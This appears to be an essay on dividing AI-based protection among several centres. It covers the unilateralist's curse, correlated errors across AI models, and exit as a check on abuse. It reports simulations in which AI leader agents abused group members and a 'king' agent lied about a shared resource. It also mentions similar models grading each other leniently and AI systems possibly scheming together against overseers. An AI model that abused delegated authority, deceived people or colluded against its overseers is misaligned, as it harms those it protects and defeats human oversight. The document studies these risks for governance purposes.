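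In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A single landowner could cause this damage, however many others thought importing rabbits was a bad idea.

In the paper's model, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each actor estimates V with an independent random error. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly estimates V as positive, the chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the weakest-link formula again, with an error of judgement in place of a failed defence.

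If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one actor has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the step. The chance that at least one actor takes it is about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten.

None of these actors is selfish or biased. Ten protective AI systems that all sincerely aimed at the common good could have the same problem. One of them might publish a pathogen's genome to help vaccine makers, although the other nine had rightly judged that attackers would benefit more. One might also release a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, which could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria but might be impossible to recall.

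Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. One is for actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. AI systems could do this much faster than committees, but sharing does not always produce agreement, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share. Another is for actors to demand a larger expected benefit before acting. Under the paper's assumptions about how good or bad such steps usually are, each of two actors should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates the benefit at more than 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent.

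Voting is simpler. If at least six of the ten actors in the example had to approve the harmful step, the chance of it being taken would fall from 82 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But a vote only among those who can act may be skewed, because actors who judged a technology too dangerous may never have developed it, and would then have no vote on its use. Bostrom and colleagues discuss including others, such as everyone the decision affects.

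Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If a step would be beneficial by the same margin, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it, so at least one of ten actors would veto it about 82 per cent of the time. A rule requiring six votes would approve it about 99 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example of this kind of blocking.

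All of these remedies face a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Many scientific and political advances also began with somebody who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved the past, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on. But Bostrom and colleagues also reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

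The objection is strong for warnings but weak for irreversible steps. If a health official reveals that a government is hiding an outbreak, others can check the claim and correct it if it is wrong, but nobody can recall an organism that has already spread around the world. A polycentric system could therefore let any centre raise an alarm while requiring wide agreement before anyone takes an irreversible step.

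Costly but reversible actions, such as closing an airport, fall between those extremes. Suppose each of ten independent monitors has a 5 per cent chance of missing a real outbreak and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm during the year. If one alarm is enough to close the airport, the system almost never misses an outbreak, but it has a 40 per cent chance of closing the airport needlessly. If closure requires three alarms, the chance of a needless closure falls to about 1.2 per cent, and the chance of missing an outbreak is still only about 1 in 600 million. The best number of alarms to require depends on how much worse a missed outbreak would be than a needless closure.

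### When there is no time to consult

Agreement takes time, and some threats grow quickly. An outbreak that doubles every three days becomes about 25 times larger in two weeks. If ten governments must all approve a response, the slowest one determines when it begins. If each has a 95 per cent chance of answering within a day, all ten will do so only about 60 per cent of the time, but at least six almost always will. Majority rules therefore save time as well as reducing the power of a single veto.

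For faster threats, even a majority may take too long. Bostrom argues that the means of stopping a sudden danger would have to exist before anybody discovered the danger, because no government could build a surveillance system in the few days that might remain. A state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that it would still make oppression more likely, since somebody could later switch it on for other purposes.

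Centres can also agree in advance on who will decide. One rule that Bostrom and colleagues examine gives the decision to the tallest member of the group. Nobody would adopt this rule, but it removes the unilateralist's curse without any communication, because only one person's judgement counts. In their comparison of five actors, it avoided most of the losses that occurred when everyone acted alone. However, the chosen person may be wrong or biased.

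A more sensible rule might allow the centre that first confirms an outbreak to order a 48-hour halt to travel from the affected city. The order would end automatically unless a majority of centres renewed it. If the first centre failed to act, a named deputy could order the halt instead. This would give one decision-maker enough power for the emergency without making that power permanent.

AI systems could consult one another in seconds, which would reduce the need for a single decision-maker. But a vote among these systems would leave people out unless human institutions had already decided which actions the systems may take and for how long.

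In a nuclear crisis, slowing decisions down is usually better than helping the protectors act faster. The United States once kept some bombers in the air at all times so that they would survive a surprise attack, but Bostrom notes that this increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Weapons that can survive a first strike on the ground or at sea give leaders more time to check a warning. An AI system that launched missiles within seconds of an alarm would take that time away.

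### How to divide the work

When a task needs a single decider, several centres can give one body authority over that decision while keeping the power to replace it. For many of the most dangerous tasks, the centres need one minimum standard and several protectors to apply it. Varian's weakest-link model supports a common standard. In the model, making participants pay for any failure does not generally produce enough care, but making them pay only if they fall below a set standard can. Holding reluctant states to such a standard is a separate problem.

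| Suits | Task | How efforts combine | Bostrom's type | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many centres | Designing vaccines | Best-shot | Type-1 | Laboratories try different designs |
| Many centres | Writing software fixes | Best-shot | Type-1, if a flaw could devastate civilisation | Several teams search for flaws and test fixes |
| Many centres | Checking that an experiment is safe | Best-shot, if others heed a warning | Type-0 | Separate teams repeat the calculation |
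| Many centres | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Aggregate-effort | Type-2b | Everyone contributes under common reporting rules |
| One decider | Choosing which asteroid mission to launch | Best-shot, but attempts may interfere | None | Several countries prepare; an agreed body chooses |
| One decider | Releasing a gene drive | Any one actor can commit everyone | Type-0, if the harm is hidden | An agreed body decides after wide consultation |
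| One decider | Ordering the first halt in a fast outbreak | Depends on the speed of one response | Type-1 | A designated centre acts; a majority must renew the order |
| Both | Controlling dangerous biology | Weakest-link | Type-1 | One minimum standard; at least two monitors for each territory |
| Both | Installing software fixes | Weaker-link | Mostly Type-2b | One tested fix; many owners install it |
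| Both | Maintaining nuclear restraint | Weakest-link for restraint, better-shot for verification | Type-2a | Common limits; several inspectorates |
| Both | Containing dangerous AI | Weakest-link for preventing release, best-shot for safety research | Type-0, Type-1 or Type-2a | Common limits on development; overlapping monitors and separate research teams |

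## Overlapping protection when AI systems fail in the same way

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau (1969) argued that overlap can keep a government working, though reformers have usually treated overlapping agencies as waste. He began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to such backups. He thought duplication lets unreliable parts make up a reliable whole, and that the American constitution does the same with its separate branches and levels of government.

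The argument depends on the backups failing independently. Scott Sagan (2004) questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure, because they might all fail for the same reason, leave the work to one another, or make managers feel safe enough to take bigger risks.

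In a guard force, the shared cause of failure is often an insider. Each new recruit adds to the chance of hiring somebody who is working with the attackers, and that person may be able to defeat the whole force. Sagan and the nuclear-security specialist Matthew Bunn later wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It reports that insiders committed or assisted every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. It also discusses the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, who still had Sikh bodyguards after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of those bodyguards killed her that October.

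Machines can share a cause of failure in less obvious ways. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. The United States relied on a radar at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. It kept a B-52 circling overhead so that, if the radar stopped reporting, the crew could say whether the base had been destroyed or had only lost communications. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at once, and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

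Unlike redundant parts in a machine, people may also do less when they know they have backups. A health ministry that knows nine others are watching for the same viruses may cut its own monitoring budget, just as countries wait for another country to develop a vaccine.

Sagan gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example of excessive confidence, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather might stop a rubber seal in a booster rocket from working. Four senior managers at the manufacturer supported a delay until an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold disabled both. Governments might similarly allow riskier biological research because they believe several monitors would catch any accident.

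In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that nobody knew how strong these effects were. In Sagan's model of shirking, each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, starting from 75 per cent, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective than they were, the force as a whole soon becomes almost 100 per cent effective as it grows. A larger force can also limit the damage an insider does. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task.

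Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force to see which of Sagan's effects could make hiring more guards reduce security. Infiltration alone could do this. Shirking wasted money and made infiltration worse, while greater risk-taking made hiring backfire only if something else also went wrong. The simulated force recovered when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more. Most of the model's assumptions come from Sagan, so the results show how those assumptions fit together more than whether they are true. Still, they are a reason not to add protective AI systems faster than people can learn to check them.

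### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose, as before, that each protector has a 0.05 chance of failing in a year, but that a fifth of this comes from a cause that disables every protector at once. It might be a flaw in an AI model that they all use. The remaining 0.04 is independent. Two protectors then fail together with probability

0.01 + 0.04² = 0.0116,

compared with 0.0025 if their failures were fully independent. A third protector lowers the figure only to about 0.0101, and no number of further copies can bring it below 0.01.

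Sagan describes a different mechanism in aircraft engines. He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures, such as a fire, destroy all the other engines, so each extra engine adds its own chance of destroying the rest. According to Sagan, Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. Protectors could have the same problem if an attacker could take over one and use it to disable the others. If a fifth of each protector's failures spread in this way, the chance that all n protectors fail is 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.04ⁿ.

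| Number of protectors | All fail, if independent | All fail, with one shared cause | All fail, if some failures spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% | 2.15% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.98% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 1.00% | 5.85% |

When failures can spread between protectors, two protectors work best and six do worse than one. Centres can reduce the risk of spread by exchanging warnings without letting any system change another's software.

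A shared cause of failure matters most where protection looks strongest. With ten territories and three independent protectors in each, the chance of at least one gap in protection over a century is about 12 per cent. If a single worldwide cause accounts for a fifth of every protector's failures, that chance rises to about 66 per cent.

### How alike AI models are

The figure of one-fifth is only an illustration, but researchers have begun to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two models that judge the same claims. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

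p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the example above, ρ is about 0.19.

Several studies have found higher correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors on 1,000 items was 0.39. If two protectors each failed 5 per cent of the time and their failures had this correlation, they would fail together about 2.1 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as in the example.

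Kohli converts this correlation into a number of "effective" votes. For k models with average correlation φ, the formula is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), which gives 2.18 for the nine models. Adding more similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Since the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three sets of items, considerably more than the models.

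Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal test of 15 models, those that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3.

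Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often an entire group fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but different chances of all failing together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest public models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. The result still looks like the floor in the worked example, a set of cases that every model gets wrong, however many models there are.

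Using more capable models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so they may still fail together less often overall, but adding a second one helps less than its accuracy suggests.

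Similarity is a particular problem when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Each of the nine gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for their accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. An inspectorate could make the same error if it checked an AI system with a closely related model.

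It is less certain whether models also converge on the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5 per cent used the river, but the rest included dozens of other comparisons, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also note that the original study did not measure how varied human answers would be, and conclude that the published evidence does not establish that models give similar answers in general. Changing the instructions made the answers more varied, so if health agencies used AI models to list the attacks they should prepare for,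 they could ask for unlikely possibilities as well as the obvious one.

All these studies used written questions, and the models were wrong far more often than a good protective system should be. The results therefore can't be used to calculate how strongly the failures of two pathogen monitors would be correlated. But they show that models from different companies can fail together much more often than independent systems would, so anyone who claims that several AI protectors are independent needs to demonstrate it.

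### Where the similarity comes from

Developers train many language models with similar methods and on much the same public text, so an error or omission in that text can affect all of them. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, and that this pattern was stronger among models that had received instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Their preliminary analysis suggested that using different architectures might not be enough to make models diverse.

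Some models inherit errors more directly, when a company builds its product on another company's model or trains a new model on an older one's output. A biased threat assessment could pass from one model to another this way, and the centres using them might take the models' agreement as confirmation. On the larger of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. These effects are modest compared with the average agreement of 42 per cent, and models that shared neither still showed most of the agreement above chance.

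Shared hardware and suppliers can make AI systems fail together even if their models have nothing in common. Different protectors may run on chips with the same defect or depend on the same cloud provider. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including machines at airports and hospitals. Their owners had separately chosen the same security supplier.

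### What diversity requires and what it costs

Buying models from different companies is the simplest way to add variety, but it may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families, using signals inside each model to estimate whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with a second method of reading these signals it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A model from a different family sometimes makes more mistakes, which cancels the benefit.

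That result may understate how much diversity could help highly reliable protectors. In the study, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest were coincidence. If two protectors each failed 5 per cent of the time, correlation would account for most of their joint failures, and the same reduction in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, would cut those failures by about a quarter.

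Protectors are likely to differ more if they rely on different kinds of evidence. One health agency could sequence sewage while another tracked hospital admissions and a third tested air travellers. An attacker might design a virus that a sequencing model mistook for something harmless, but the agency tracking hospital admissions could still notice the people it made ill. Similarly, Landau's pilot survived because the controls that replaced the rudder did not depend on it. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) uses the DC-10 airliner as an example of backups that failed together. The lines of its three hydraulic systems ran close together in the tail, and in 1989 fragments from a shattered engine cut all three. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the people on board survived the crash landing.

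How much centres gain from using different AI systems also depends on how they combine their judgements. For 98.4 per cent of questions in the test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. The best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent because the models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right. Where people can check an answer independently, as a laboratory can check for a virus, it is better to investigate an alarm from any one system than to wait for a majority. This requires enough staff and laboratories to handle the additional false alarms.

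Checks for contradiction can find some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims cannot both be true. The method misses cases in which the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no contradictions does not prove that the models share no errors.

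A more serious objection is that a varied set of AI systems may include a less safe one. Models can behave quite differently from one another when they hold authority. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) reports simulations in which GPT-6 Sol began exploiting group members more often than GPT-6 Luna did in matched situations. If one developer has taken much more care than the others, replacing some of its systems with rivals' products could make the world more dangerous.

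The strength of this objection depends on what each system can do. If the task is to notice a threat, even a fairly unreliable system helps if its failures are independent of the others'. If one system misses 5 per cent of threats, adding an unrelated system that misses 20 per cent leaves a 1 per cent chance that both miss a threat. Adding a similar system that also misses 5 per cent, but shares a fifth of its failures with the first, leaves a higher chance of 1.16 per cent.

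However, similarity reduces risk when a single system can cause a catastrophe by acting. Suppose that each of ten systems has a 1 per cent chance of taking a disastrous action. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 per cent, but if they are identical copies that always behave alike, it remains 1 per cent. Centres can get much of the benefit of variety without this added risk if they use many different systems to watch for threats but let only a few well-tested ones act, and still require wide agreement on irreversible steps.

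Using different AI systems also takes more money and skill. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and a system chosen for being different may be less capable than the best one available. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated use of one model when the members were of similar quality, but that combining models rarely beat the single best one on tasks with checkable answers. A centre that maintains several systems must also train staff to understand each one and fix each one's flaws separately. This may be worthwhile for detecting pandemics, where missing a threat could cause irreversible harm, but wasteful for routine work.

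AI systems might also fail together by cooperating against the people who oversee them. The calculations above treat failures as accidents, and a correlation measured in ordinary use would be little help in predicting the failures of systems that behaved well until they had an opportunity to act together. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity between models could make it easier for them to cooperate, including in scheming. Using systems from different developers may reduce this risk but cannot rule it out, so people still have to do some of the monitoring without help from any AI system.

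Centres can measure accidental joint failures by giving all their protectors the same staged threats, such as harmless test samples that resemble a new virus, and counting how often they all miss the same one. They would need about 300 representative tests, with at least one protector catching the threat each time, to be 95 per cent confident that the joint failure rate was below 1 per cent. The result would apply only to the kinds of threat the testers thought to include.

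## How centres are kept from abusing those they protect

A protective system can catch every threat and still harm the people it protects. A health agency might use its sewage monitors to find neighbourhoods where people take illegal drugs and pass the results to the police. A state that ran a shared defence against computer attacks might withhold repairs from a smaller country until that country made a trade concession. Having many centres does not rule this out, since each could abuse the people who depend on it.

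### Leaving as a way to punish abuse

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to an organisation that treats them badly. They can complain, which he called "voice", or leave, which he called "exit". A system with several centres seems well suited to exit because people have somewhere else to go. In the theory of competitive federalism, as the economist James Buchanan (1996) summarised it, the prospect of exit limits political control.

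*Exit, collective action and polycentric political systems* (2010) points out that the Ostroms' school paid little attention to how the ability to leave affects cooperation, for better or worse. One worry is that the most cooperative members will leave first and the free riders will stay. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* derived that prediction from the assumption that everyone maximises their own earnings, but in its experiment cooperators left no more often than anyone else.

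A threat to leave also has to matter to the ruler. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game in which a government has taken something from a citizen, who can leave, complain or put up with it. The government gives it back only if the citizen would be better off leaving than putting up with the loss, and the government values her continued support more than what it took. "Leaving" includes voting for the opposition or moving savings abroad. If either condition fails, the citizen has no reason to complain, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a government treats people well.

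### Why a large group's leader has less to lose

In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues published a model of how much abuse the threat of exit can prevent. Agents can act alone or join a group and let its leader, who is the group's centre, make decisions for them. Groups save money because members share a fixed cost. The model has seven quantities:

- m is the number of people in the group, including the leader.
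- κ is the fixed cost of running a group for one round. Everyone in the group pays an equal share, κ/m, while an agent acting alone pays all of κ.
- ℓ is what each member other than the leader loses per round by giving up control.
- d is what the leader gains, and the victim loses, in each round that the leader abuses one member.
- δ is the chance that the game continues after each round.
- L is the number of rounds for which members are locked in before they can leave.
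- α is the chance that an abused member discovers the abuse and leaves at the next opportunity.

The minimum group size depends on whether joining is worthwhile. A member who is not abused pays κ/m + ℓ instead of κ, so joining makes sense only if

m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

The maximum depends on the leader's temptation. If one member leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) per round. This increase shrinks quickly as the group grows, whereas the gain from abusing one member stays the same. The threat of exit therefore deters abuse only if

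m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ/(d(1 − δᴸ)).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group that meets this condition "accountable". Their simulations set the fixed cost at 1, the loss of control at 0.6, the gain from abuse at 0.4, the chance of continuing at 0.99 and the lock-in at 5 rounds, and assume that every abused member leaves. In a group of two, each member's cost would be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is more than the cost of acting alone. In a group of three it would be about 0.93, so the minimum group size is three.

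A leader who abuses one member for five rounds gains about 1.96, after allowing for the chance that the game ends early. In a group of seven, the leader loses only 0.024 per round once that member is gone, but the game is likely to go on for a long time, so the expected total loss is 2.26, more than the gain. In a group of eight, the expected loss is only 1.70, so abuse benefits the leader. In a group of 30, the expected loss is about 0.11.

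Groups that are both accountable and worth joining therefore have between three and seven members. For all 30 agents to belong to such groups, there must be between five and ten leaders, since four groups of seven would hold only 28 agents. Earlier arguments for many centres relied on problems that differ in scale, such as smog and playgrounds. In this model, even a single task can require several centres, because a leader with too many members has little reason to treat each of them well.

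The size limit depends on the assumptions. If members could leave after every round, a group could have up to 16 members and remain accountable, but if they were locked in for 20 rounds, the limit would fall to three. It would be four if only a quarter of abuses led to a departure. A higher fixed cost makes each member more valuable to the leader, but it would have to be about 18 times as high before exit could restrain a leader of all 30 agents. There may also be no suitable size. If members lost 0.9 by giving up control, a group would need ten members to be worth joining, which would be too many for it to be accountable.

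Above the limit, the fear of losing one member is no longer enough to make a leader behave well. The group can still exist, though, and its leader may behave well for other reasons.

### What AI agents did with this power

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had AI agents play the game in five matched pairs of simulations. Each simulation had 30 agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two models in the study, and lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. In one simulation of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the leader of the other 29. In the other simulation, every agent began alone, and one volunteer became the first leader. Between epochs, abused members had to leave, other members could leave, and agents without a group could volunteer to lead one.

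An epoch counted as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. Of the 200 epochs, 117 were polycentric, and every simulation had at least eight. But the groups kept changing. They grew, some to 14 members, because adding members lowered each one's share of the cost. They also lost members after abuse and formed again around old or new leaders.

| | One leader at the start | No leader at the start |
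|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Time that agents spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under abuse, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Leaders could take more than 100 per cent of the gains because members sometimes lost more to abuse than they had saved by joining. Members as a whole would have been better off alone in four of the five simulations that started centralised, but they gained a little in all five that started decentralised. Five pairs are too few to establish how much the starting point matters, but leaders received most of the benefit of cooperation under both conditions.

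The researchers also showed a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that Luna's agents had faced and asked what it would do. Each model volunteered to lead in more than 96 per cent of cases, but they differed more in how they used the position. In 1,988 matched situations, Sol began new abuse 41.8 per cent of the time and Luna 31.8 per cent. When Luna did begin new abuse, it chose a larger share of the available victims, but Sol chose more victims overall. Sol's answers did not affect the simulations, so nobody knows how a society of Sol agents would have developed.

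Both models abused members more often in groups of more than seven, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts no abuse in smaller groups, but in those groups Luna began new abuse in 21 per cent of situations and Sol in 31 per cent.

The most likely reason is that leaders expected to replace the members they lost. The formula assumes that a departed member's place stays empty for the rest of the game. In the simulations, new members could join at the next opportunity, and former members often regained the option to return. If a replacement arrives after one epoch, a leader of seven loses about 0.11 from a member's departure instead of 2.26. Even a leader of three would lose only 0.78, well below the 1.96 gained from abuse, so exit would not deter abuse in any group large enough to be worth joining. Exit would deter a leader of seven only if the leader expected the place to stay empty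 for about 200 rounds, twice the length of the simulations.

The models' written explanations fit this account. In the 440 situations where Sol began new abuse and Luna did not, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs that would follow a departure, while Sol's were mostly about members who would return or be replaced by newcomers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not show what caused a decision.

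The experiment is evidence that leaving does little to punish a leader who can easily find a replacement, but its figures do not predict how often AI protectors would abuse people. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own payoff and described abuse neutrally, as an "alternative treatment". There were no courts or auditors. Abused members could not warn anyone else, so newcomers could not tell an abusive leader from an honest one. Abuse also only transferred a fixed amount, whereas a real protector could imprison a critic or leave a city undefended.

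### Separate centres that behave alike

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish "structural polycentricity", or how authority is divided among centres, from "behavioural diversity", or whether those centres act differently in similar circumstances. A system can divide authority among many centres that act much alike. If ten countries each run their own pathogen monitors and all refuse to let outsiders inspect them, their citizens have no better authority to turn to.

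In the simulations, one model controlled all 30 agents, so a member who left an abusive leader could only join another leader run by the same model. The comparison between Luna and Sol shows that changing the model can change how leaders behave, but not whether leaders that share a model tend to abuse members at the same time. Research on shared errors among AI models gives some reason to expect that they do.

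Having centres that behave differently helps members only if at least one centre treats people better than the others and members can find out which one. Adding a different model does not help them if it starts new abuse more often, as Sol did.

### When nobody can leave

Some protective services allow exit. A city can buy pathogen monitoring from another laboratory, and a hospital can hire another company to secure its computers. But *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* treats exit as moving beyond the reach of the effects that a group's members have on one another, and no country can move beyond the reach of the largest dangers, such as a global pandemic. Nor can a country escape a protector able to watch every city from orbit or shut down AI hardware worldwide, even if it renounces that protector's authority.

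Payment creates another difficulty. In the model, an agent that leaves must bear the whole fixed cost itself, but a country that stops paying for pandemic prevention still benefits whenever other countries stop an outbreak. If acting alone cost nothing, no group would be worth joining, and members would leave good protectors as readily as bad ones. Protectors could secure funding by making payment compulsory, but then their members could no longer punish them by leaving.

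Advanced AI may also weaken the other condition in Clark and colleagues' game, that the ruler needs the citizen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Some states that live on oil revenue are already less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. Many more states could be in that position if AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the government's revenue. Even dictators depend on human guards, who sometimes refuse orders. A protector that used AI for both its income and its security force would have little to fear from a tax strike or a mutiny.

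Exit would also protect some members much better than others. In the model, all members are equally valuable, but a global protector would be badly weakened if the United States or China withdrew its money and computing power, and barely affected if a small island state left. Small members could make up for this by leaving together. With the values used in the simulations, the leader of 30 agents would be deterred from abusing one of them if 12 would leave permanently in protest, which requires 11 agents to give up an arrangement that requires little of them for the sake of another.

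An experiment in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026) suggests what can happen when people cannot leave and have no other means of punishment. It adapts a game Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues designed for human players. Four agents run by the same AI model drew money from a common pool, which could refill between rounds if they left enough in it. In some versions, one agent had more power. A "boss" could see what the others had taken before choosing its own amount, and a "king" could also take everything that was left. In the last version, the king also told the others how much the pool contained and could lie.

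Averaged over eleven models, the share of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Results varied widely by model, and the pool survived every game with GPT-4o or Gemini 3.1 Flash as king but none with GPT-5. An unaccountable ruler may therefore behave well, but when GPT-4o could also misreport the pool, the pool survived in 60 per cent of games.

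Detecting the lie was not enough to protect the other agents, because they had no way to stop the king. In a separate test, the model o4-mini identified every false announcement, yet in the game its pools ran out after an average of 1.2 rounds. If only the protector knew how serious a threat was, it would have a similar advantage, since it could exaggerate the danger to justify more power.

A limited form of exit might still work for global protection. Common rules could require every territory to have protection but let its government choose among several approved centres, as many countries require drivers to buy insurance but let them choose the insurer. Nobody could then avoid paying by leaving, and a centre that mistreated people could lose its role in their territory. This would work best for tasks such as inspecting laboratories, where a centre needs access that a government can refuse.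 It would not help against a centre that could use its satellites or software without the government's permission.

Such a choice would also need a public record of how each centre had behaved. Without one, an abusive centre could replace each member who left with someone who didn't know about the abuse, as leaders did in the simulations. The government making the choice might itself be the abuser. If a monitor helped a government track its critics, the government would have little reason to switch, so its critics would need another body to complain to.

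### Courts, audits, rivals and removal

Exit is weak where protectors are most powerful, so preventing abuse there depends mainly on other checks. Paul (1992), in *Accountability in Public Services*, a paper written at the World Bank, argued against relying only on supervision from above and recommended combining it with exit or voice. In his account, people choose between exit and voice based on the money or effort each requires and how much improvement they expect from it.

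Courts can deter abuse in large groups where the threat of exit cannot, because a penalty need not shrink as a group grows. In the simulated game, abusing one member for five rounds brought the leader a gain of 1.96. If a court always discovered the abuse and imposed a penalty when the five rounds ended, a penalty of slightly more than 2 per victim would deter it in a group of any size. If the court discovered only a quarter of abuses, the penalty would have to exceed 8. The court must also be able to collect the penalty, which is much harder from a nuclear-armed state than from a company.

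The court must also remain independent of the centres it judges, and people must be able to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if AI systems draft and interpret most laws, those laws could become too complicated for people to follow without AI help. Someone with a complaint against a protective AI system might then need a similar system to explain their rights.

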